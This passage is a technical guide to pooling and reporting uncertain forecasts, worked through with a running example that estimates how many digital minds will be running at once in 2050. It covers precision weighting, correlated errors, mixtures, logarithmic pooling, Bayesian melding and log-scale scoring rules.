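Pooling merges two probability distributions for the same quantity into one. Both have to describe the number of systems that will be running, in the same unit, and neither can be only an upper limit. Ignoring these conditions usually shifts the median far more than changing the pooling method does.

In the running example, demand has a median of 48 million concurrent systems and a log spread of 0.94. The supply estimate to pool with it is the one that uses the guessed compute share, which has a median of 870 million and a log spread of 1.70. If we instead pooled the 10% ceiling with demand by precision weighting, the first method below, the median would be about 540 million. Taking the smaller of demand and supply gives 47 million. Pooling the ceiling would therefore raise the forecast more than elevenfold because of chips that nobody wanted to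 use for digital minds.

Mixing units causes a similar error. If a forecaster used Shiller's figure of 1.34 billion existing systems without converting its units, the pooled median would be 1.2 billion, 13 times too high.

The demand estimate also needs a check, because demand matches the realised number only if shortages are unlikely, as they are in the running example for 2050. A forecast for the next few years should apply the cap first.

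### Weighting by precision

The precision of an estimate is 1 ÷ σ², where σ is its log spread. If both estimates are sound and their errors are independent, the best combination weights each by its precision:

μ = (μ₁ ÷ σ₁² + μ₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

σ² = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the base-10 logarithms of the medians, 7.68 for demand and 8.94 for supply. The precisions are 1.13 and 0.35, so demand gets 76.6% of the weight and supply 23.4%:

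0.766 × 7.68 + 0.234 × 8.94 = 7.975.

The pooled estimate has a median of about 94 million and a log spread of 0.82. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 million to 3.9 billion, compared with 690,000 to 3.3 billion for demand alone. Adding the supply estimate more than triples the bottom of the range but raises the top only slightly. The median doubles, but the mean rises only from about 500 million to 570 million, because a narrower distribution has a smaller upper tail.

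Working in logarithms avoids a bias that Lista (2016) describes for particle physics in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*. Suppose two detectors count 80 and 120 events, and a physicist takes the square root of each count as its uncertainty. The lower count then appears more precise and gets more weight, so the weighted average is 96 instead of 100. The bias is much worse for numbers that differ by orders of magnitude. If the demand and supply estimates had the same percentage uncertainty, weighting the raw figures of 48 million and 870 million would give about 50 million, while weighting their logarithms would give 204 million.

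The weights depend on log spreads, which are judgements. If Shiller's supply ranges were 90% intervals instead of 95% ones, the supply estimate would have a log spread of 2.02 and the pooled median would be 80 million. If the demand estimate's log spread were 1.3, the median would be 140 million. These changes are small compared with an interval that spans more than three orders of magnitude.

### When the estimates share errors

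Precision weighting treats the two estimates as independent evidence, but Shiller's estimates both depend on the same judgement about how much the public wants person-like AI.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth no more than a smaller number of independent ones. For k equally precise sources, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of every pair, that smaller number is

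k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is the correlation between sources, the effective number of independent sources can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many sources are pooled. The 67 experts in Caviola and Saad's survey would count as fewer than two independent experts at a correlation of 0.5, and fewer than five at 0.2.

Demand and supply aren't equally precise, so they need a more general formula. Physicists use the "best linear unbiased estimate", or BLUE, which Lista traces to the 1930s. It gives supply the weight

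w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and demand the rest. The pooled variance is

σ² = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

| Correlation of errors | Weight on supply | Pooled median | Log spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 94 million | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 77 million | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 54 million | 0.94 |
| 0.55 | 0% | 48 million | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | −15% | 31 million | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | −62% | 8 million | 0.74 |

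When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the supply estimate adds almost nothing to the demand estimate. Each error can be split into a part that both estimates share and a part of its own. Averaging cannot remove the shared part, which has a variance of ρσ₁σ₂, or 0.80 here. The demand estimate's total variance is 0.88, so adding the supply estimate can reduce it by at most 0.08.

The supply estimate's weight reaches zero when ρ = σ₁ ÷ σ₂, or 0.55. At higher correlations the weight is negative and the pooled median falls below both estimates. This follows from the assumptions, because a correlation this high means that a shared error moves the supply estimate further than the demand estimate. If the supply estimate is far above the demand estimate, a shared error has probably pushed both up, so the true number is likely to be below both.

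Few forecasters know a correlation well enough to rely on that argument. At 0.99, the formula gives a median of 1.7 million and a log spread of only 0.29, which is far too precise for two such vague estimates. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) warns that combining highly correlated values may not be sensible for this reason. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) treats negative weights as a sign that further correlation will reduce the stated error instead of raising it. Lista also notes that assuming a correlation of 1 isn't always cautious. In the running example, the cautious value is 0.55, where the pooled spread is widest. If the formula gives supply a negative weight, it is safer to use demand alone.

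A forecaster can estimate ρ from the size of the shared error. Suppose uncertainty about the public's appetite for person-like AI gives both estimates the same error, with a log spread of 0.6. The shared variance is 0.36, and dividing it by σ₁σ₂ gives a correlation of about 0.23. The supply estimate then gets 17% of the weight, and the pooled median is 79 million with a log spread of 0.89. A correlation of 0.5 would need a shared error with a log spread of 0.89, almost as wide as the whole demand estimate, so it is probably too high for Shiller's figures.

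Better still, the forecaster can put both models in one simulation and draw the shared inputs once per run. Each run would use the same level of public appetite to set adoption on the demand side and the compute share on the supply side. The forecaster could then measure the correlation between the two sets of results instead of guessing it. Lista similarly recommends that, where possible, physicists combine the full models behind measurements instead of just the published results.

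### The equal-weight mixture

A mixture, or linear pool, averages the probabilities instead of the logarithms:

P(N > x) = ½ P₁(N > x) + ½ P₂(N > x).

A simulation of the mixture draws the number of systems in each run from either the demand or the supply distribution, with equal probability. The median is about 135 million, not far from the 94 million given by precision weighting, but the 95% interval runs from about 560,000 to 540 billion. The mixture gives a 14% chance of more than 10 billion concurrent systems, compared with 0.7% under precision weighting.

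Precision weighting assumes that both models are sound and that each misses the true number by a random amount, so the true number is probably where the two distributions overlap. A mixture assumes that one model is right and the other may be useless, and that nobody knows which. Because the supply model might be right, a mixture treats its extreme outcomes as possible, however unlikely they are under the demand model.

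The difference is easiest to see with narrow estimates. If the medians are still 48 and 870 million but both log spreads are 0.2, precision weighting gives a 95% interval of 108 to 387 million. Most of that interval lies between 118 and 353 million, a range that is very unlikely under both estimates. The mixture puts only about 2.5% of its probability there and has a peak near each median. Its spread increases with the distance between the estimates, whereas the spread from precision weighting depends only on their stated uncertainties. A gap this large needs an explanation before anyone pools the estimates, but if nobody finds one, the mixture at least shows that the estimates conflict.

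The mixture also preserves any exaggeration in the wider estimate. In the running example, the top of the mixture's 95% interval is the 95th percentile of the supply estimate, and its mean is about 900 billion, nearly all of it from the supply estimate. Someone who thought the demand model had an 80% chance of being the right one could give it 80% of the weight. That would cut the chance of more than 10 billion systems from 14% to about 6%, but the mean would still be in the hundreds of billions.

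### The logarithmic pool

A logarithmic pool multiplies the two probability densities after raising each to a power, and the powers add up to 1:

f(N) ∝ f₁(N)^α × f₂(N)^(1−α).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the result must be rescaled so that its total probability is 1. For normal distributions, *Combining probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple solution, which uses the precision-weighting formulas after multiplying each precision by the power applied to its distribution.

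Equal powers of one half leave the relative weights unchanged, so the median is again 94 million. But they halve both precisions, which doubles the variance and raises the log spread from 0.82 to 1.16. The 95% interval runs from about 500,000 to 18 billion.

The logarithmic pool is wider than the precision-weighted estimate because it allows for the possibility that the two forecasts may rest on the same information. If the forecasts are identical, the logarithmic pool returns the same forecast, while precision weighting divides its log spread by √2, as though the second forecast contained new information. The logarithmic pool is a compromise between the two forecasts, so it can be wider than the narrower one.

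This pool also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that the population will exceed a billion and another gives 80%. Then new evidence appears that is four times as likely if the population will exceed a billion as if it won't.

- Logarithmic pool: the odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1 combine into even odds. The evidence then raises the chance to 80%. If the forecasters update first, to 50% and 94%, pooling still gives 80%.
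- Linear pool: averaging first gives 50%, which the evidence raises to 80%. If the forecasters update first, the average is only 72%.

A drawback is that any outcome with zero probability in either distribution has zero probability in the pool. The log-normal supply estimate gives no probability to a population of exactly zero, so pooling would remove any probability that the demand model gives to digital minds never catching on. The forecaster has to add that outcome back after pooling.

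The answer also depends heavily on the powers. De Carvalho and colleagues compare several ways of choosing them:

- Make the pool as uncertain as possible. For normal distributions this always gives the widest one all the weight, so the running example would become the supply estimate alone.
- Minimise the total divergence of the two original distributions from the pool. This also favours the wider distribution. Demand would get a power of about 0.18, and the median would be near 260 million.
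- Learn the powers from data. In one example, four experts estimated the survival probability of a unit, with average guesses from 0.70 to 0.95, and then 9 of 10 trials succeeded. After those ten results, the experts' estimated weights ranged only from 23% to 27%.

No outcomes exist yet from which to learn the weights for the population of 2050, but a forecaster can still treat the weights as uncertain. De Carvalho and colleagues did this when pooling six Brazilian studies, which estimated HIV prevalence among men who have sex with men at between 7% and 24%. With equal weights and normal distributions, the pooled interval was about 10–15%, which didn't overlap the intervals from three of the studies. Drawing the weights at random from a prior distribution widened the pooled interval to 6–25%.

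### Bayesian melding and the bowhead whale

Biologists who estimated the number of bowhead whales had the same kind of problem. Their population model started with the stock before commercial whaling, subtracted recorded catches and added natural growth. Plausible values for the original stock and the growth rate gave a distribution for the present number of whales. The biologists also had a direct estimate of the present number, made without the model, so they had two prior distributions for the same quantity.

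An earlier method, Bayesian synthesis, treated the two as separate uncertain quantities and then imposed the condition that they were equal. Critics showed that it suffered from the Borel paradox, in which the answer can depend on how one writes the condition. The running example shows how serious this problem can be when demand and supply are treated as independent and then required to be equal.

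- Written as "supply ÷ demand = 1", the condition gives a median of 94 million, the same as precision weighting.
- Written as "supply − demand = 0", it gives 2.6 million.

Exact equality between the two estimates has zero probability, so the calculation has to use cases where they are nearly equal. Which cases it uses depends on whether "nearly equal" means within 1% of each other or within a thousand systems of each other. The second definition selects far more cases with small populations, because two small numbers easily fall within a thousand of each other.

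Poole and Raftery solved this in 2000 with Bayesian melding, which pools the two priors logarithmically by raising each to a power and multiplying them. Because the powers add up to 1, the result is the same whether the forecaster works with the number of systems or its logarithm. Precision weighting can give different results on the two scales, so using logarithms there has to be justified separately, on the grounds that errors in these forecasts are multiplicative.

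Melding then carries the pooled result back to the model's inputs. In the running example the model is the supply formula, N = K × f ÷ c, and the demand estimate plays the part of the direct whale estimate. With equal powers, the steps are:

1. Draw many sets of values for capacity K, compute share f and compute per system c, and calculate N for each set.
2. Give each set a weight of √(demand density at N ÷ supply density at N).
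3. Draw again from these sets in proportion to their weights.

Sets that imply far more systems than people are likely to want now appear less often. The surviving sets give new distributions for all the inputs:

| Quantity | Median before | Median after | Log spread before | Log spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, K | 3.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Compute share, f | 0.1% | 0.045% | 1.02 | 0.92 |
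| Compute per system, c | 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Concurrent systems, N | 870 million | 94 million | 1.70 | 1.16 |

The pooled median is about 9 times lower than the supply median. Each input accounts for part of that reduction in proportion to its share of the variance, so capacity, the least certain input, changes the most. Pooling also makes the inputs correlated. High capacity now tends to occur with a low compute share (the correlation between their logarithms is about −0.27), because high values of both would imply too many systems.

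Melding revises the inputs as well as the total, while other pooling methods change only the total. A forecaster can then calculate chip or electricity use from inputs that agree with the pooled population. The old inputs would be inconsistent with it.

But some of these changes are hard to justify. Melding cuts the median capacity by almost two thirds, though an estimate of how many people will want AI friends is little evidence of how many AI chips the world will make. This happens because melding revises inputs according to how uncertain they are, regardless of whether the demand estimate should affect them. A forecaster who doesn't want to revise the capacity K can hold it at its median and meld the other two inputs. The compute share then falls to about 0.03%, compute per system rises to 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the pooled population is about 136 million. This version fits the running example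 better, because demand enters the supply estimate through the compute share. However, its log spread leaves out the uncertainty about capacity, so the forecaster should repeat the calculation for several values of K.

De Carvalho and colleagues explain that Poole and Raftery chose equal powers because the same expert had assessed both bodies of evidence, so neither prior came from a more reliable judge. The same argument applies to Shiller, who chose the inputs for both estimates. It would be weaker if one estimate came from a team with a good record.

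Unequal powers can suit a direct prior that only sets limits, such as one that treats every population between zero and a fixed maximum as equally likely. This prior can have a power close to zero. The veto still rules out anything above the maximum, and the inputs otherwise keep nearly all their original information. This works when the maximum is known, but an uncertain maximum still calls for the short-side rule.

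### How forecast reconciliation differs

The term "reconciliation" can cause confusion here because in forecasting it means making forecasts of parts add up to the forecast of a total. A company might forecast sales separately for each shop and for the whole country, and find that the shop forecasts don't sum to the national one. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Bayesian Modeling* (2023) calls forecasts coherent when each level equals the sum of the levels below it.

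In 2011, Hyndman and colleagues introduced a widely used least-squares method in a paper on "optimal combination forecasts". In the notation of *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022), a matrix G combines all the original forecasts into revised forecasts of a basic set of series, usually the parts, and a matrix S converts these into revised forecasts for every level. A later method, MinT, chooses G to minimize the variance, assuming the original forecasts are unbiased.

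Suppose that separate forecasts give 60 million virtual friends, 40 million virtual secretaries and a total of 130 million for the two together. The parts add up to 100 million, so there is a gap of 30 million. Least squares spreads the gap evenly:

70 + 50 = 120 million.

If the standard deviation is 20 million for the total and 10 million for each part, and the errors are independent, the total should move four times as far as either part. This gives 65 + 45 = 110 million.

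Here the three forecasts are of different quantities linked by addition, whereas the demand and supply estimates are of the same quantity, and neither is part of the other. Reconciliation would be useful within the demand side, for example to make the estimates for Shiller's 16 uses agree with an independent forecast of their total, or to make national counts add up to a world count.

The supply formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so standard reconciliation applies only to their logarithms. Reconciling the logarithms with the demand estimate by the minimum-variance method gives the same medians as melding with equal powers, including a compute share of 0.045%. But the log spread of N is 0.82, as in precision weighting, because the method treats demand as new and independent evidence. Taking logarithms doesn't help if the model also adds up separate uses, since the logarithm of a sum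 isn't a sum of logarithms. *Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) deals with such cases.

### Choosing a method

The choice of pooling method depends mainly on what the supply figure means and how one of the estimates could be wrong. Shiller's two estimates share errors, so weighting them by precision as if they were independent makes the running example look more certain than it is. Melding fits better if both models seem reasonable, while a mixture is better if there is reason to suspect that one of them is the wrong kind of model.

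| Situation | Method | Median in the running example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply is only a ceiling | Short-side rule, no pooling | 47 million | 690,000 to 2.8 billion |
| Both forecast the realised number, with independent errors | Precision weighting | 94 million | 2.3 million to 3.9 billion |
| The same, but with a shared error of known size | Weighting with a correlation (0.23 here) | 79 million | 1.4 million to 4.4 billion |
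| One model may be wrong, and nobody knows which | Equal-weight mixture | 135 million | 560,000 to 540 billion |
| Both models are reasonable but overlap, or the inputs must match the result | Logarithmic pool, with melding for the inputs | 94 million | 500,000 to 18 billion |
| The estimates describe different populations, or a large gap has no explanation | Report both separately | 48 million (demand) and 870 million (supply) | 690,000 to 3.3 billion (demand) and 400,000 to 1.8 trillion (supply) |

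## Reporting uncertainty that spans several orders of magnitude

With the 10% ceiling on computing, the running example has a median of 47 million concurrent systems in 2050 and a mean of 410 million. The population could plausibly be anywhere from a seventieth of the median to 60 times the median, but neither number shows this range.

Without the ceiling, the mean is about ten times the median and lies near the 86th percentile, so the true number has about a one in seven chance of exceeding it. The mean also depends heavily on rare outcomes, since populations above 1 billion have an 8% chance of occurring but contribute about three quarters of it. Widening the log spread from 0.94 to 1.2 would raise the mean more than fourfold without changing the median. Anyone who uses the mean should therefore state how they chose the top of the range.

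### Which figure a decision needs

| Decision | Figure to use | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on preventing harm to AI systems, if total harm is proportional to their number | Mean | 410 million |
| Whether someone else's single figure is more likely too high or too low | Median | 47 million |
| How much capacity to build, if a shortage costs nine times as much per system as spare capacity | 90th percentile | 700 million |
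| Whether to prepare rules that matter only above 1 billion systems | Chance of exceeding 1 billion | 7% |

The capacity row uses a rule from inventory planning. The best percentile to build for is the cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the costs of a shortage and a surplus, or 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%. With present-day chips, the median population would need about 8 gigawatts, the mean about 70 and the 90th percentile about 120. A grid planner who took the median as the central case would build about one-fifteenth of the capacity this rule recommends.

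### What multiplying best guesses hides

People have made the same mistake with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the average lifetime of a civilisation, to estimate how many civilisations we could detect in our galaxy. Many have put a single best guess into each factor, got a large number and wondered why nobody has found any of these civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes largely from treating the guesses as certain.

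Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the middle value, 0.1, for every factor gives a point estimate of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives an average of 100 civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance that the galaxy is empty. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

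The mean is 100 civilisations in both calculations. But in some draws several factors are low together, which makes their product tiny. In half of the draws, the expected number of civilisations is below 9.

Sandberg and colleagues applied the Drake equation using ranges based on current science. The resulting distribution for the number of civilisations had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. There was a 52% chance that the expected number was below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 38%.

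These percentages depend on a judgement about how easily life begins, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A smaller standard deviation would give a smaller chance of an empty galaxy. However, when they replaced their own ranges with combinations of values that other researchers had published for each factor, they still got a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

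Forecasts of AI populations are uncertain by far fewer orders of magnitude, but their point estimates also hide low outcomes. Multiplying and dividing the medians of the supply inputs gave 870 million concurrent systems, yet the supply estimate gives a 4% chance of fewer than a million. The robot pets are a starker case, because one draw calculated by hand gave 158 million of them in 2050, while half of Shiller's simulated futures contain none.

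### A fuller report of the running example

Four figures describe the running example much better than one:

- The median is about 47 million concurrent systems.
- The 95% interval runs from about 700,000 to 2.8 billion.
- There is about a 7% chance of more than 1 billion.
- There is about a 4% chance of fewer than 1 million.

Readers don't need to know what a log-normal distribution is to understand the last two. Forecasters should choose the thresholds before they see the results, because otherwise they may pick whichever threshold gives the most striking percentage. Preferably, the thresholds should be numbers at which somebody would act differently.

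Published figures rarely need more than one significant figure. Rounding 47 million to 50 million moves the estimate by 0.03 orders of magnitude, about 3% of the log spread. Even the worst case, rounding 1.49 down to 1, moves it by less than a fifth of the log spread. Publishing "47.3 million" would imply knowledge that nobody has. Forecasters should still keep the extra digits in their calculations, because rounding errors can add up across steps.

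Charts should use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal factors. On an ordinary axis from zero to 2.8 billion, half of the probability would fall in the first 1.7% of the width. The curve's peak would also mislead readers. Before the ceiling is applied, the peak would be at about 450,000 systems, which is less than a hundredth of the median, and the chance of a population smaller than 450,000 is under 2%. On a logarithmic axis, the same distribution peaks at its median. Labels such as "1 million", "10 million" and "100 million" help readers who don't expect each step to be ten times the last.

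### The chance that there are none

Zero doesn't fit on a logarithmic axis, and a log-normal gives it no probability, although Shiller's conclusion allows for "nearly none".

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that no digital minds will exist and uses the running example for the other 95%. The median falls from 47 million to about 41 million, and the mean falls from 410 million to 390 million. The chance that there will be fewer than a million rises from 4% to about 9%. The bottom of the 95% interval becomes zero, because zero has a 5% chance and the interval leaves out only the lowest 2.5%.

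An interval from zero to a few billion hides what the forecaster knows about the futures in which digital minds exist. It is clearer to report a 5% chance of none and, if there are any, a 95% interval from 700,000 to 2.8 billion. Separating the two matters even more when zero is likely. If the probability of zero rose above 50%, the median would be zero, while the mean would still be about 200 million.

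### Scenarios and percentiles

Readers easily mistake scenarios for percentiles when a forecaster prints a low, a middle and a high figure side by side.

The running example treated Shiller's "highly conservative" and "highly optimistic" scenarios for computing capacity as the ends of a 95% interval only because the calculation required a distribution. Shiller gives neither scenario a probability. He calls the first extremely conservative, because companies would have to stop improving chips and stop raising production, so the chance of a lower capacity may be much less than 2.5%. He also calls all five of his scenarios lower bounds, so he doesn't consider even the highly optimistic one an upper limit.

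Even if that assumption were correct for capacity, it wouldn't hold for the number of systems. Combining the highly conservative capacity with the median compute share and compute per system gives about 2.8 million systems, which is near the 7th percentile of the supply estimate. The highly optimistic capacity gives 84 billion, near the 88th percentile. The distribution extends beyond these two results because compute share and compute per system also vary.

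Scenarios are still useful for showing how the answer depends on a particular assumption. Each needs a name that describes what happens in it, since "optimistic" could mean optimistic about chip production or about human welfare. The next table recalculates the running example under three scenarios.

| Scenario | Median, concurrent systems | Chance of more than 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 47 million | 7% |
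| Digital minds can get at most 1% of computing, not 10% | 42 million | 6% |
| Chips and chip production never improve | 35 million | 2% |
| Every system runs all the time, not 6 hours a week | 1.1 billion | 51% |

Each percentage is the chance of more than 1 billion systems if its scenario happens, and doesn't measure how likely that scenario is. To get a single overall probability, a forecaster has to assign each scenario a probability and use those probabilities as weights to average the percentages.

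### Ranking the inputs

Readers also need to know which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty. A forecaster can rank the inputs by their share of the log variance. In the supply estimate, capacity had the largest share, at 45%.

Supply hardly ever limits the capped forecast, so nearly all of its uncertainty comes from demand, and it needs a different ranking. If the active share had a log spread of 0.4, it would contribute about 15% of the variance in the number of concurrent systems people want, and the number of existing systems would contribute the other 85%.

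That ranking seems to conflict with the table of scenarios, in which changing the active share had by far the largest effect. They differ because the scenario has systems running all the time instead of 6 hours a week, which is a 28-fold change, or 3.6 times the assumed log spread. Someone who considers always-on systems a realistic possibility should use a much wider distribution for the active share, which would move that input up the ranking. Checking the ranking against a few scenarios is a good way to find input ranges that are too narrow.

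Variance shares also leave out any input that can make the result zero, because zero has no logarithm. For robot pets in 2050, if adoption has reached its ceiling and Shiller's ranges are 95% intervals, the size of the target market contributes 52% of the log variance, leaving aside population growth. The adoption ceiling and the number of pets per owner contribute 24% each. The most important question is whether anyone launches a suitable product, but it doesn't appear in this ranking. Forecasters should list such inputs separately, above the others.

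Sandberg and colleagues use another test of whether one input drives a conclusion. They set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, with no uncertainty, and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy fell only from 52% to 41%. An AI forecaster could likewise fix all the inputs but one and see whether the threshold probabilities change much.

### Correcting a headline

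A report's headline figure can easily differ from its results. Shiller writes in his abstract that "hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050", but the demand median in his table is 1.34 billion, and in his conclusion he puts the medians "in the low billions".

If the median in the table grew at a steady rate between 2030 and 2035, it would pass 100 million late in 2033. The executive summary gives hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, which is roughly consistent with the table. The abstract's figure for 2050 fits 2035 better.

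The word "could" is another problem. A population of hundreds of millions could exist by 2050 whether its probability is 5% or 95%, so the sentence is almost impossible to prove wrong. A better headline would be:

Shiller's demand model gives a median of about 1 billion digital minds in 2050 and a mean of about 10 billion. The upper estimate is about 90 billion, and the number could be close to zero. These figures count all digital minds in use, most of which may be idle at any given moment.

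A note should explain that the median and the upper estimate are sums of the figures for 16 uses, so neither is a true percentile of the total. The headline also leaves out the supply-side figures, because they count systems running at the same time and would need converting before they could be included.

### How readers respond to ranges

Forecasters may worry that such a wide range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website.

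In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two averages was too small to distinguish from chance.

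Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 people read an article about unemployment. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. It found that a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

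The word "estimated" alone didn't make readers think a number was less certain, so "an estimated 47 million systems" isn't an adequate warning of uncertainty. In the experiment that tested the most formats, a range reduced trust when it was given without a central figure, but not when it was given with one.

The results don't transfer directly to a forecast for 2050. The experiments covered uncertainty about present or past facts, which van der Bles and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty about the future. The experiments also used much narrower ranges. The widest in relative terms, a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000, spanned a factor of about 13, compared with about 4,000 in the running example. Readers might reasonably decide that a forecast this imprecise isn't worth much, in which case lower trust would be the right response.

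Readers may also fail to notice how wide a range is. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the unemployment range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was large or small without context. A comparison could provide that context, such as saying that the running example's interval extends from the population of a large city to about a third of the people on Earth.

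### Making the forecast scorable

A forecast is much more useful if someone can later check it, so the forecaster has to specify the unit, the date and the data source in advance. "Billions of AI agents by the 2030s" specifies none of these. "The average number of digital minds running at once worldwide in June 2050" specifies the unit and the date, but somebody still has to decide which systems qualify and produce the count.

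Nobody publishes that count today. Forecasters can partly get round this by using the same model to predict something that organisations already measure, such as Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock of AI chips, a year or two ahead. Scores on such forecasts won't test the assumptions about 2050 directly, but they can show whether a forecaster's ranges are usually too narrow.

Scoring should be on a logarithmic scale. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, make this case for epidemics, where numbers also grow exponentially and vary by orders of magnitude. On an ordinary scale, the largest outbreaks dominate the average score, and overestimating a growth rate worsens the score more than underestimating it by the same amount. Taking logarithms first makes the score a measure of relative error. When they rescored European COVID-19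 forecasts this way, the ranking of the models changed. The new scores penalized models more for failing to predict a rise from low numbers and less for missing the downturn after a peak.

A simple score needs only a median and an interval. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* gives the interval score as the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it:

IS = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance outside the interval).

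Here l and u are the ends of the interval and α is the probability it leaves out, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and the penalty is 40 times the distance. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* combines this with the error of the median m. With one interval and an outcome y, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [0.5 × |y − m| + (α ÷ 2) × IS] ÷ 1.5.

Lower scores are better. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe.

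Suppose the outcome is 5 million concurrent systems. In base-10 logarithms, that is 6.70, and the running example has a median of 7.67 and an interval from 5.84 to 9.45.

- The outcome is inside the interval, so IS is just the width, 3.61.
- The median is wrong by 0.97, or a factor of about 9.
- WIS = (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.025 × 3.61) ÷ 1.5 = 0.38.

A competing forecast is narrower, with a median of 100 million and a 95% interval from 30 to 300 million. The outcome falls 0.78 orders of magnitude below that interval, which adds a penalty of about 31.

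| Outcome and scale | Running example | Confident rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million, log scale | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 5 million, ordinary scale | 61 million | 53 million |
| 100 million, log scale | 0.17 | 0.02 |

On the ordinary scale, the rival gets the better score even though the outcome was only a sixth of the lowest number in its interval. The running example does worse because the ordinary scale heavily penalises its interval for being billions of systems wide. On the log scale, the running example scores better. The rival would score much better on that scale if the outcome were 100 million, so the log scale doesn't simply favour wide intervals. One outcome is never enough to judge a forecaster, so these scores are most useful when averaged over many forecasts.

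Bosse and colleagues warn that taking the logarithm of the score, instead of taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, is improper, and in their simulation it rewarded overconfident models. To handle outcomes of zero, they add a small number *a* to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. This makes little difference to numbers more than 50 times as large as *a*.

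The choice of *a* can greatly affect the score when the outcome is zero. In the running example, an outcome of zero would give a score of 6.5 with *a* = 1 and 2.5 with *a* = 10,000. Forecasts of a million or more would hardly change with the larger *a*. A forecaster should therefore state *a* together with the forecast.

### A template statement

The numbers in the statement below come from the running example and are illustrative, not a forecast. A forecaster can substitute their own details and present them in the same sequence.

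The forecast for the average number of digital minds running at once worldwide in June 2050 has a median of about 50 million, a mean of about 400 million, and a 95% interval from 700,000 to 3 billion. There is a 7% chance of more than 1 billion and a 4% chance of fewer than 1 million. All these figures are conditional on digital minds catching on to some extent; there is a separate 5% chance that there will be none. The figures are also based on each system running for about 6 hours a week. If every system ran all the time, the median would be about 1 billion. The largest source of uncertainty is how many digital minds people and companies will want. In 2051, an independent panel will estimate the number from AI providers' usage records, using Shiller's definition of a digital mind. It will score the forecast with the weighted interval score, after adding 10,000 to every number and taking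 base-10 logarithms.
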